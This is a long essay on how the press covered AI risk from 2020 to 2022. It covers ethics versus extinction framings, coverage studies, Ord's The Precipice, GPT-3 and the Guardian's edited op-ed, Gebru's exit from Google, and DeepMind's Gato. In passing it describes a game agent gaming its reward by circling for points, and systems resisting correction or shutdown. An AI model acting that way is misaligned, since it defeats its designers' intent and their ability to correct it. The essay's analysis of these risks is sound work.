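# AI risk in the press from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

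## Two accounts of AI's dangers, and AI news up to 2021

From early 2020 to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, journalists wrote about two kinds of danger from artificial intelligence (AI). Some articles covered harm that software was already doing, such as a medical program that put white patients ahead of sicker black ones. Others covered machines not yet built that might escape human control and end human history.

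Scholars of the news call this kind of emphasis framing. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) uses the word for the way journalists make some elements of a story stand out above others. The AI-ethics framing presents AI's danger as harm that existing systems do to people, such as bias, surveillance or unaccountable corporate power. An example is the October 2019 Washington Post headline "Racial bias in a medical algorithm favors white patients over sicker black patients". The existential-risk framing presents the danger as the possible extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity by future systems. An example is the April 2016 headline "End of Humanity? Artificial Intelligence could destroy us 'within decades' warns expert", from the website of the British newspaper the Express.

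Both headlines come from a large collection that Crépel and Cardon (2022), in *Robots vs algorithmes*, sorted with language-processing software. They found that critical articles about robots and autonomous machines differ in vocabulary, including dates, from those about algorithms. In the robot articles, the victims are "humans" or "humankind", typical verbs are "destroy" and "enslave", and the time is "the next 50 years". The algorithm articles describe discrimination, privacy and censorship problems affecting women, black patients, gay people or Facebook users, and they usually name the company responsible.

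Stephen Hawking gave a short version of the argument behind the existential-risk framing in 2017, which Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, quotes from the Independent. He said the real risk is competence, not malice, because a very intelligent system will be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people are in trouble if its goals differ from theirs. Researchers call the underlying problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. They worry most about alignment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a human or better. Several of the systems that made news after 2020 were large language models, which are programs that can write because they are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

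Two more terms come from the circles where the existential-risk argument found many of its supporters. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists have a special reason to fear human extinction, because it would prevent all later generations from living, and there could be a great many of them. But people don't have to be longtermists to fear extinction, since it would also kill everyone now alive.

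### Piper's two factions

In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published by the news site Vox on 10 August 2022, Piper (2022) assigned each view to a group of researchers. People in AI ethics worked in universities and at major AI labs, mostly on data privacy and bias. Her example of bias was a system that refuses a woman the credit card limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. People in alignment also worked in universities and at some labs, though fewer. They feared that methods of training and oversight would matter less and less as systems grew more powerful, and that humanity would end up handing its future to systems whose goals it did not understand and could no longer influence.

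The case for the ethics view rests on existing evidence. For example, an auditor can compare the woman's credit limit with the man's. Stanford HAI's *Ethical Challenges of AI Applications* (2021), a chapter in a yearly report on the state of AI, listed privacy intrusion, discrimination and opaque decision-making among current harms, and called for developers to address such problems before deploying a system. On this view, these harms have identifiable victims, companies and agencies can be held responsible, and regulators can act now, whereas none of this is true of a catastrophe that depends on future inventions and may never happen.

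Alignment researchers answer that waiting for such evidence is a mistake. While systems are weak, people can notice a failure of control and correct it. If a system is strong enough to resist correction, people may not be able to recover from the first serious failure, so researchers have to work on control before the danger is visible. This argument depends on two forecasts: that someone will build systems that capable, and that today's methods of control will not keep up with them. A reader has little reason to put extinction ahead of a biased credit system unless they accept both forecasts, in which case they will find it hard to put anything else first.

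In a passage that also appears in the Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022), Piper wrote that the two camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other". People in AI ethics thought that alignment experts were ignoring real problems and obsessing over future ones. Their complaint is that while the public worries about a hypothetical catastrophe, the bank goes on refusing women credit. Someone who accepts the alignment argument could likewise complain that if readers learn to think of AI risk as a fault that a company can patch, they have no reason to prepare for a system that nobody can fix.

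The hostility is a little odd because, as Piper pointed out, the two groups often worked on similar problems. Racist text from a language model harms people today, which makes it a problem for AI ethics. If the model's designers tried to prevent it and failed, it is also a small failure of alignment.

Few newspaper readers can have known about the quarrel, since even Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing, had only recently learned of it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk that Aaronson gave in Texas in November 2022. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI to work on AI safety, the label that alignment researchers often use for their field. He admitted that only months earlier he had taken "AI ethics" and "AI safety" for more or less the same thing, and said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

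### What Nguyen and Hekman counted

A content analysis codes a set of articles by fixed rules and counts what they contain, which lets researchers measure how the press divides its attention. Nguyen and Hekman did one on AI news from January 2010 to May 2021, using software for most of the coding. They searched four outlets for "AI", "A.I." and "artificial intelligence", and kept an article if a term occurred at least twice in the text or once in the title or short description. That left 3,098 articles: 1,249 from the Guardian, 701 from Gizmodo, 694 from Wired and 454 from the New York Times.

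Nguyen and Hekman grouped the articles by vocabulary to find out what they were about. The software kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and dropped words that occurred in fewer than five articles or in more than 40% of them. It then gave more weight to words that were frequent in one article and rare in the rest, so "chess" would help distinguish an article more than "company" would. Articles with similar weights were grouped by k-means clustering, a standard method that assigns each article to the nearest of a set number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its articles, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Nguyen and Hekman chose 14 groups and named them after looking at the ten most typical words in each. "Robots in Culture" was the largest, with 691 articles, ahead of "A.I. & Research" with 564.

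To detect risks, they read a preliminary sample of 180 articles and compiled a dictionary of words and phrases that signal four "data risks". The software flagged every article that contained any of them. To check the results, two researchers then coded 210 random articles by hand. They agreed with the software on an article's main frame in 90% of cases, and about as often on whether it mentioned a risk.

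The yearly number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then began to fall. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that coverage in three American dailies peaked in 2019 and then declined. By either count, the press was losing interest in AI when the events of 2020 took place. The subject had also become more political by then, and the number of articles on governance and regulation had grown from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

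The tone became more critical over the decade. Nguyen and Hekman scored each article by how closely its words resembled a starting list of positive and negative words. On average, the New York Times was slightly negative (−0.15) and the Guardian close to neutral (−0.02), while Wired (0.08) and Gizmodo (0.32) were positive. Even so, the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her coauthors, who found that most research described AI coverage as largely positive and economic in its framing.

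The risk counts are the part of the study that bears most directly on the two framings.

| Data risk | Examples from the dictionary | Articles | Share of all 3,098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | discrimination, racism, sexism | 931 | 30% |
| Surveillance | privacy, privacy intrusion | 756 | 24% |
| Cybercrime and cyberwar | cyber-attack, cyber-crime | 621 | 20% |
| Information disorder | fake news, misinformation | 279 | 9% |

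An article can count in more than one row. The shares here are calculated from the counts because the study's percentages do not quite match its totals. It reports the 1,761 articles with at least one risk as 54.9% of the sample, when the figure should be 56.8%.

Data bias was most common in the governance articles, where the dictionary flagged it in 204 of 294. But the dictionary also flagged it in 61 of the 110 articles about AI weapons, twice as many as it flagged for cyberwar. Some of those articles may well discuss biased targeting, but others may have been flagged because "discrimination" is also a term in the ethics of war for telling soldiers from civilians. A word search cannot easily tell the two senses apart, or a passing mention from a main theme, so 931 is probably somewhat too high as a count of articles about biased software.

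A larger problem for comparing the two framings is that the study's dictionary had no category for extinction or loss of control. Nguyen and Hekman cite earlier work on stories of machine uprising and say that their list of risks is not exhaustive. But an article warning that AI might end humanity would count as having no risk in it if it contained none of the listed words. The study shows that bias was the most common of four present-day harms, but it gives no figure for extinction to compare with the 931. A larger follow-up, *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data* (Nguyen, 2023), has the same gap. It examined 5,423 articles from 2010 to 2021 and sorted the risks into the same four kinds.

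### Counts that include extinction

Crépel and Cardon come closer to a comparison, though their material covers only 2015 to the end of 2019. They gathered 29,342 articles on AI and algorithms from 47 American and British newspapers and trained a program to pick out those with a headline critical of the technology, which came to 2,091, or 7.1%. They then mapped which terms occurred together in those articles and named the clusters. The largest, at 22%, was about web algorithms such as Facebook's news feed and YouTube's recommendations. "Future of AI" was second at 18%, followed by job automation (14%), killer robots (11%) and facial recognition (10%).

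The clusters on web algorithms and facial recognition together hold 32% of the articles, against 18% for the cluster that contains the extinction stories. Adding the smaller clusters on predictive policing, profiling and health algorithms would widen the gap a little. Present-day harms have a clear but not overwhelming lead, though 18% overstates the share about extinction, because the same cluster includes articles about machines that only outdo people or make them useless. Crépel and Cardon also split their map into "robots", with 53% of the articles, and "algorithms", with 47%. Those figures don't show which framing was winning, because the researchers drew the line to get two halves of comparable size, and the robot half includes articles on lost jobs, weapons and sex robots.

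The trend is perhaps more useful than the totals. "Future of AI" kept a fairly steady share over the five years, while facial recognition and deepfakes (faked video or audio made with AI) rose sharply in 2019, and killer robots and job automation fell. Present-day harms had a growing share just before 2020. The authors do not claim that their sample is representative, and a program that classifies headlines will miss the worry in an article with a neutral headline.

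A survey by Brigitte Nerlich on a University of Nottingham blog includes the years after 2019. In June 2023 Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for articles that combined "existential risk" with AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with an upturn from around 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers from 2007 on. She published a graph of the worldwide total but no yearly numbers, so the survey does not give the number of such articles for 2020, 2021 or 2022. Her search would also have missed stories about the "end of humanity" that never used the phrase "existential risk".

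Even so, 200 is a small number. The Guardian alone contributed 1,249 articles to Nguyen and Hekman's sample, which covers a shorter period, and Nerlich's 200 include the burst of alarm in the first half of 2023. Nerlich wrote that when she began drafting the post, she had heard the word "alignment" only in connection with car tyres.

Nerlich's survey does offer examples. In 2012 the British press reported on Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. From 2014 to 2017 the warnings came mainly from famous men such as Hawking and Elon Musk, and from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. For 2020 Nerlich has a single example, an April Guardian article about *The Precipice*, a new book by Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Her entry for 2022 centres on the astronomer Martin Rees. The Sunday Telegraph quoted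 him in September as saying that people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence. She has no entry for 2019 or 2021, which may reflect only her choice of what to mention.

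## 2020 and 2021: two books, GPT-3 and a dismissal at Google

### *The Precipice*, March 2020

Bloomsbury published Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in Britain on 5 March 2020, and Hachette published it in the United States on 24 March, as countries were going into lockdown. The book is about existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. He put the chance of one in the next hundred years at one in six and gave a figure for each main source of danger. Reviews in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and The New York Review of Books discussed his estimates.

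| Source of danger | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

On these figures, AI makes up about three fifths of the total risk, and natural disease adds almost nothing to it. Ord did not consider COVID-19 a plausible existential threat, according to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020).

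Editors still chose the pages on disease. The Guardian printed an edited extract that, according to Ord's own Future of Humanity Institute, discussed COVID-19 alongside earlier pandemics and then turned to the risks of biotechnology. It was the most-read article on the Guardian's US site on the day of the book's launch, according to *#72*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In *We're all playing Russian roulette*, an interview for Oxford alumni, Lofthouse (2020) wrote that the Guardian had "already pounced" on the section.

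Other outlets also linked the book to the coronavirus. Axios treated it as a source of lessons for the pandemic. Vox introduced Ord on an April podcast, *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities* (2020), by saying the coronavirus was a reminder that "tail risk is real". The New Yorker wrote in a short notice that month, quoted on the publicity site for The Precipice, that the book "seems made for the present moment". Raines (2020) opened *How to avoid extinction* by saying that lockdown was either a very good or a very bad time to read it. In December, Sparrow (2020) described it in *Defending the far future*, a review for the Australian Book Review, as a book in which pandemic risk is "a central concern". That description fits the chapter on engineered diseases, but a reader who knew only the coverage might have been surprised to find AI at the top of Ord's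 list of risks.

The reviews from the week of publication were less tied to the news. David Sexton in the Evening Standard compared the book with *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari's bestselling history of humankind. Bryan Appleyard in the Sunday Times admired the science but doubted that the book would turn humanity away from its self-destructive habits. *How close is humanity to destroying itself?* (Chivers, 2020), in the Spectator, did not mention the coronavirus. One of its eleven paragraphs covered engineered pandemics and another covered AI. Chivers explained that Ord, like Hawking, feared AI that was competent, not rebellious. Such systems would follow their instructions literally and miss what was intended, as computers already do, with lethal results. Chivers added that researchers in surveys put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 20, but he did not give Ord's own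 estimate, which is twice as high.

The one-in-ten estimate is also missing from the Axios article, from Sparrow's review and from two others that barely mentioned AI. John Gibbons, an environmental journalist writing for The Irish Times, spent most of his review on climate change and Ord's optimism. He covered AI and biotechnology in a single sentence, and thought that Ord argued "not entirely convincingly" for the size of these newer risks. Atkinson (2020), in *The Precipice*, a bishop's review for the Church Times, listed uncontrollable AI as one of five dangers and moved on to the book's neglect of spiritual life. Readers of these pieces could learn that Ord feared AI, but not that he thought it more dangerous than all the other risks combined.

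Jim Holt gave the fullest treatment almost a year later, in the New York Review of Books of 25 February 2021. He spent five paragraphs on AI and two on pandemics, and explained the alignment problem by name. He also tried to reconstruct Ord's one-in-ten figure, which seemed to him to come from multiplying a 50% chance that AI surpasses human intelligence this century by a one-in-five chance that the result is catastrophic.

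Holt was not persuaded that readers should change which risks they worry about most. He assumed that each century of civilisation has a value V and that the risk of catastrophe stays at one in six per century. Humanity can then expect about six more centuries, worth 6V. Halving the risk doubles the expected value to 12V, and removing every human-made risk raises it to 10,000V. Each reduction makes the next one more valuable, so nobody alive today could say they had sacrificed enough. Holt thought this reasoning would draw concern away from climate change and towards "notional threats" such as rogue AI. His arithmetic is a problem for anyone who counts all future centuries at full value, but it doesn't show that the one-in-ten estimate is wrong.

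Sparrow's complaint was nearly the opposite. He thought Ord lacked "the courage of his convictions" in asking only that AI developers proceed with caution. Ord did not demand more because he thought a few rogue developers could defeat a ban. Sparrow replied that they could also defeat regulation whenever it interfered with their profits. He added that people who warn about new technologies often avoid threatening the companies that sponsor their conferences and institutes.

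### GPT-3, from May 2020

OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, described its large language model GPT-3 in a paper on 28 May 2020. The main novelty was size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. Freethink's *The most impressive language generator yet* focused on this increase. GPT-3 could often stay on a subject for several paragraphs, while GPT-2 tended to drift off topic after a few sentences. It could also take on a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue. An article from the Australian university RMIT reported that people could tell GPT-3's articles from human ones only about half the time, roughly as often as they would by guessing.

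The teaching site Saylor Academy quotes the dangers that OpenAI's researchers named: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and the pretexts that con artists use. People might misuse the program in all these ways soon after getting access to it.

In July OpenAI began to give selected users access to GPT-3, and samples of its writing spread on social media. By August "hundreds of media outlets" had covered the system, according to *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tested GPT-3 on everyday situations and found that it treated grape juice as a deadly poison and a bathing suit as suitable clothing for court. They concluded that it had learned how words go together but nothing about the world. Their article appeared in MIT Technology Review, which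 was consistently sceptical. In July the magazine had run *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, with a warning under the headline that the system would not bring true intelligence any closer.

The New York Times columnist Farhad Manjoo was more alarmed. On 29 July he called GPT-3 "amazing", "spooky" and "more than a little terrifying". The paper's news report of 24 November, by Metz (2020), was calmer. Despite a headline about the program learning to code, blog and argue, Metz doubted that professionals could rely on a tool that produced the right text only half the time. He quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said GPT-3 was very articulate but did not plan and did not really have a goal.

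Riedl's remark is a good answer to stories about hostile machines, since a program without goals cannot have hostile goals. It is a weaker answer to alignment researchers, who were less worried about GPT-3 than about the systems that would follow if developers kept making them a hundred times larger.

### The Guardian's "robot"

The best-known piece of GPT-3 coverage was an opinion article that the program partly wrote. The Guardian published it on 8 September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" By the following week the page showed more than 58,000 shares, according to TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here’s why* (2020).

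Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, ran the prompts. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) reproduced the instructions, which called for an opinion piece of about 500 words in simple language, with a focus on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". GPT-3 was also given an opening in which the speaker says that it is an artificial intelligence and that many people see it as a threat, and cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race".

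GPT-3 wrote eight essays, each continuing this text. The Guardian's editors picked passages from them, cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order in places. The published article had a little over 1,100 words, so if the essays were as long as requested, the editors left out more than two thirds of the output.

Most of the article follows the instructions. The speaker says it has no wish to wipe out humans and thinks doing so would be useless. It complains that editors have killed its earlier articles and closes with a quotation from Gandhi. The article was meant to reassure people, but Mind Matters (2020) picked out a passage that does the opposite: "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind." The speaker's reason is that humans will program it to pursue misguided goals. This is a crude version of the alignment argument, which GPT-3 had presumably picked up from the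 human writing in its training data. People also supplied the existential-risk framing by putting the end of the human race in the opening lines and fear in the headline.

In a note under the article, the Guardian said it could have run any one of the essays whole but had combined the best parts "to capture the different styles and registers of the AI". It said that editing the piece was no different from editing a human contributor's article and had taken less time than many of those do.

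Critics found this unconvincing. Martin Robbins, a science writer, compared the method to pasting together lines from his spam emails and claiming that the spammers had composed Hamlet. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, said the eight original essays would have been interesting to see, and that splicing them misinformed everyone who did not read the small print. The TechTalks article pointed out that no publication had ever asked its author for eight versions of a piece to choose from. It also said GPT-3 was a thousand times larger than GPT-2, when the true ratio is a little over a hundred. Veena S (2020), a fact-checker, examined the claim in October and found "a lot of human help".

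Porr later told Laura Smith of California magazine that all the content had come from GPT-3, though not verbatim, so the editors probably didn't write the clever parts themselves. Leufer's objection still holds, because readers can't judge GPT-3 from its best passages alone, and the Guardian did not publish the rest. Within days the paper ran a reply by Albert Fox Cahn, "A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3," which argued that the program was useless without human prompts and edits.

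In *A Robot Didn't Write This Article*, Bailey argued that the hidden editing pointed to the real danger. He expected companies to use such programs to replace paid writers and call-centre staff with a few overworked people who correct a machine's output. He was just as critical of the study of AI ethics. In his view, it helped companies by fixing biased data without challenging their use of the programs to replace workers.

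### *The Alignment Problem*, October 2020

Brian Christian, an American science writer, covered both framings in one book, *The Alignment Problem*. It starts with the failures of existing systems, such as face recognition that works badly on dark skin and the risk scores that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It ends with research on keeping much more capable machines under control.

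Christian connects the two through a shared mistake, in which people want one thing but give the machine another that is easier to measure. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its data records only who was arrested, so people from heavily policed districts look more dangerous than they are. In his laboratory example, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. The later chapters cover what happens when the system is powerful and the measure is still wrong, and machines that might stay open to correction because they remain unsure what people want.

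Reviewers paid more attention to the earlier chapters. David Shaywitz, in the Wall Street Journal, focused on what goes wrong when people apply algorithms to practical problems. In Nature, Virginia Dignum reviewed the book together with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which is about the labour, minerals and political power behind the industry. Ezra Klein interviewed Christian for the New York Times in June 2021, in an episode titled "Is A.I. the Problem? Or Are We?" Klein called it the best book he had read on the technical and moral questions of AI, but none of these pieces made extinction their main subject.

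Christian's idea applies to many harms, but some fit it less well. When a company gets exactly what it wanted from a system and other people suffer, the harm doesn't come from a misunderstanding. The biggest AI controversy of that winter was about a company's intentions.

### Timnit Gebru leaves Google, December 2020

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote on Twitter that the company had fired her. Google said she had resigned.

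The two sides agreed on much of what had happened. Gebru and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, and in November her managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said that if Google did not meet them she would work out a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list that Google's diversity efforts were achieving nothing. A manager replied that Google would not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation immediately, partly because of her message to the list.

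Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that Gebru's team had sent the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that Google did not usually enforce its two-week rule for reviews. Gebru maintained that she had never resigned. She had offered to discuss a leaving date, which comes close to resigning, but "dismissal" is more accurate because Google chose the day and gave her no chance to reconsider.

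The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021. Its authors included the linguist Emily Bender, and Mitchell signed it under a transparent pseudonym. They made several arguments against building ever larger language models:

- Training uses a lot of energy. They cited an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for developing one model, when an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Google researchers later argued that this estimate was many times too high.
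- A huge collection of text from the internet is not a fair sample of humanity. GPT-2, for example, learned from pages that users of the website Reddit had linked to, and two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Nobody can check such a collection properly, so its prejudices pass into the model.
- A language model joins up word sequences according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. This is the "stochastic parrot" of the title. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the text as they would trust a person.

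The Guardian's article had just given newspaper readers an example of the last point. None of the arguments involves a machine escaping control. The authors proposed that developers choose and document their data carefully before training a model.

Journalists did explain this. Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review obtained a draft and summarised it within two days, in an article headed "We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google." As that headline suggests, though, the paper was news because of what had happened to Gebru. The New York Times led with her statement that Google had fired her over a paper on bias. Nearly 2,700 Google employees eventually signed a letter of protest, and members of Congress sent the company questions. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the distrust the affair had caused but did not say that Google had fired her. Just before Christmas,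 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone.

By then coverage had shifted from what language models might do to who was allowed to criticise them. Google had used a language model in its search engine since 2019 and was also paying the people who studied the risks, a conflict of interest that readers could see without technical knowledge. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell as well, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She and Gebru returned to the dangers of lifelike text in 2022, when a Google engineer's claims about a model called LaMDA made the news.

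## July 2021 to July 2022: a count of newspaper articles, Gato and LaMDA

### What 208 articles mentioned

Nguyen and Hekman had no category for extinction in their count of AI news, but Vicsek and colleagues did report on it. They collected articles on AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022, and kept the 208 that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded the articles for 40 variables, including the drawbacks and benefits each one mentioned and the people it quoted. Their counts should be more reliable than a dictionary search, though they rest on far fewer articles.

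| Cost of AI | Share of the 208 articles |
|---|---|
| Technical shortcomings | 53% |
| Power, regulation and oversight | 27% |
| Bias, marginalisation and inequality | 25% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 19% |
| Crime, war and security | 10% |
| Fake news and deepfakes | 9% |
| Unforeseen or runaway risk | 9% |

An article can count in several rows. Extinction has no row because Vicsek and colleagues gave no exact figure, writing only that "a few articles" mentioned it. Their chart shows every type of harm that appeared in at least 5% of the sample and omits extinction, so presumably ten or fewer articles mentioned it, compared with about 52 for bias. The last row is the closest to existential risk, but it combines machines that escape control with any unexpected side effect. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and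 writers who used them tended to be criticising unrealistic visions.

The most common complaint, made in more than half the articles, was that AI did not work very well. This complaint belongs to neither framing. In July 2021, for example, Steve Lohr of the New York Times called IBM's Watson, which the company had once promoted as the future of medicine, a "sobering example" of technological hype. Five articles mentioned mass unemployment, a staple of AI coverage in the 2010s.

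Nine in ten articles focused on the present, and only five articles were mainly about the future. This probably explains much of the silence about extinction. A reporter describing a product on sale has an obvious reason to ask whether it is biased, but little reason to ask whether its successors might kill everyone. The figures don't show that journalists compared the two dangers and decided that one was minor.

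Coverage was positive overall, with benefits dominant in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. But 100 of the 208 articles came from the Wall Street Journal, which was by far the most positive of the three papers, with benefits dominant in 58% of its articles and costs in 27%. Costs dominated in 50% of the Washington Post's articles and benefits in 29%, while at the New York Times the figures were 43% and 38%. Without the Journal, the overall result reverses, with costs dominant in 46% of the remaining 108 articles and benefits in 34%.

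Tone also varied with the people quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such person. Seven of the eight articles that quoted activists were mainly about drawbacks, as were 63% of those that quoted politicians or officials. Companies may sometimes talk reporters into good coverage, but the choice of sources may also follow from the tone, since a reporter who has already decided to write a critical article will look for critics. The New York Times offers some evidence that reporters could resist companies' influence, since 38% of its articles that quoted only interested parties were still mainly about drawbacks, compared with 7% at the Journal.

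### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), two Princeton computer scientists, thought that relying on company sources was one of the main faults of AI journalism. For *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they examined more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times and two technology sites. They counted 19 problems in one 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, an educational product. Nearly all the feature's sources were company spokespeople, and it played down the work that teachers did to keep the system running. Their list also includes pictures of humanoid robots, claims about future progress without evidence, and limitations that appear only at the end of an article.

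None of the eighteen is about extinction. The subject comes up only in their closing paragraph, where they write that widely discussed stories of AI wiping out humanity "overshadow current real-world problems" such as bias. They give no evidence for this, but it was a common opinion. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed specialists who thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract the public from more pressing issues.

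Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

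The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms comes from the second study, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the effect did not recur in the third study, which had more participants. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

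This is good evidence that readers who have just seen a few alarming headlines do not stop caring about bias. But the complaint about overshadowing can also be about reporters' and politicians' time. A newspaper has a limited number of reporters and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings, so time spent on one danger may be lost to the other even if no reader's opinion changes. Hoes and Gilardi did not test that. In 2021 and 2022, extinction stories were too rare in the three American papers to overshadow anything.

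### Gato, May 2022

One of the year's few bursts of coverage about AGI began in May 2022, when DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, presented Gato. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how they converted text, images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints into sequences of numbers and trained one network to continue them, much as a language model continues a sentence. If the next item was an action, a game console or a robot arm carried it out, which allowed Gato to stack blocks, for example. Gato learned mostly by imitating recordings of programs that each specialised in one task. It had about 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, because a larger network would have been too slow to control a robot.

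DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks, with uneven results. It scored above 50 on more than 450 of them, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the performance of the specialist it had imitated. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. A robot arm controlled by Gato succeeded in two thirds of its attempts with one set of unfamiliar blocks and a quarter with another. Gato could also write captions and chat, but its replies were "often superficial or factually incorrect".

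The tests more relevant to general intelligence used tasks that the researchers had left out of Gato's training. They gave a smaller version of Gato some extra training on each task. Its earlier training helped it balance a pole and control a simulated arm, but didn't help it in a boxing game, where a network trained from scratch did better.

The headline that most readers saw emerged over about a week. On 13 May Tristan Greene published an opinion piece on the technology site The Next Web, *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI*. He compared Gato to a games console that can store 600 games, and called it a bundle of narrow models. That description was inaccurate, because Gato was a single network and some of its skills did carry over to new tasks. But Greene was right that it could not perform just any new task without further training.

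Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's developers, replied on Twitter the next day. "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote. He thought the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more varied data, and that solving those problems would deliver AGI, though he gave no date.

In the opening sentence of a second article, for The Next Web, Greene reported that, according to de Freitas, humanity was "apparently on the verge" of solving AGI "within our lifetimes". The two phrases suggest different timescales, and later coverage kept only the first. The Independent's headline for an article by Cuthbertson (2022), *‘The Game is Over’*, was "Google's DeepMind says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI". This presented one researcher's opinion about the method as a company announcement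 about the date. The current version of the Independent's page is dated 23 May, but other outlets were already repeating the claim on the 19th. That day, the Australian trade magazine B&T ran *The Robo-Pocalypse Is Upon Us!* (2022), which opens with the claim that DeepMind had "solved all the greatest problems" in building human-level AI.

Cuthbertson's article shows that its own headline was wrong, but only in about the seventh paragraph. There he reports that someone on Twitter had asked de Freitas how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and that de Freitas had answered, "Far still."

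Greene had hardly mentioned danger. In his first article he remarked that it was "a bit scary" how little OpenAI had produced with so much money and so little government oversight, and in the second he noted that these models needed filters against bias. Cuthbertson, by contrast, told readers that leading researchers feared an existential catastrophe. He cited Nick Bostrom on humans losing their place as the dominant form of life, and explained the worry that nobody would be able to switch off a system that kept improving itself. He also quoted de Freitas, who called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face", and described DeepMind's 2016 research on a "big red button" for interrupting a machine. Pakistan's Express Tribune mentioned the catastrophe in the subheading of *Google's DeepMind on the verge of achieving human AI* (2022).

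So the existential-risk framing reached readers together with an exaggerated claim about progress. That was unfortunate for people who took the risk seriously, because readers who learned that DeepMind hadn't made the claim had a reason to dismiss the warning too. A more careful reporter could have cited the risks described in the Gato paper itself. Reed and colleagues wrote that AGI safety might become harder with systems that act through many different bodies, and that a skill such as fighting in an arcade game might turn up in the wrong setting. They also warned that people might trust a robot too much because it seemed human.

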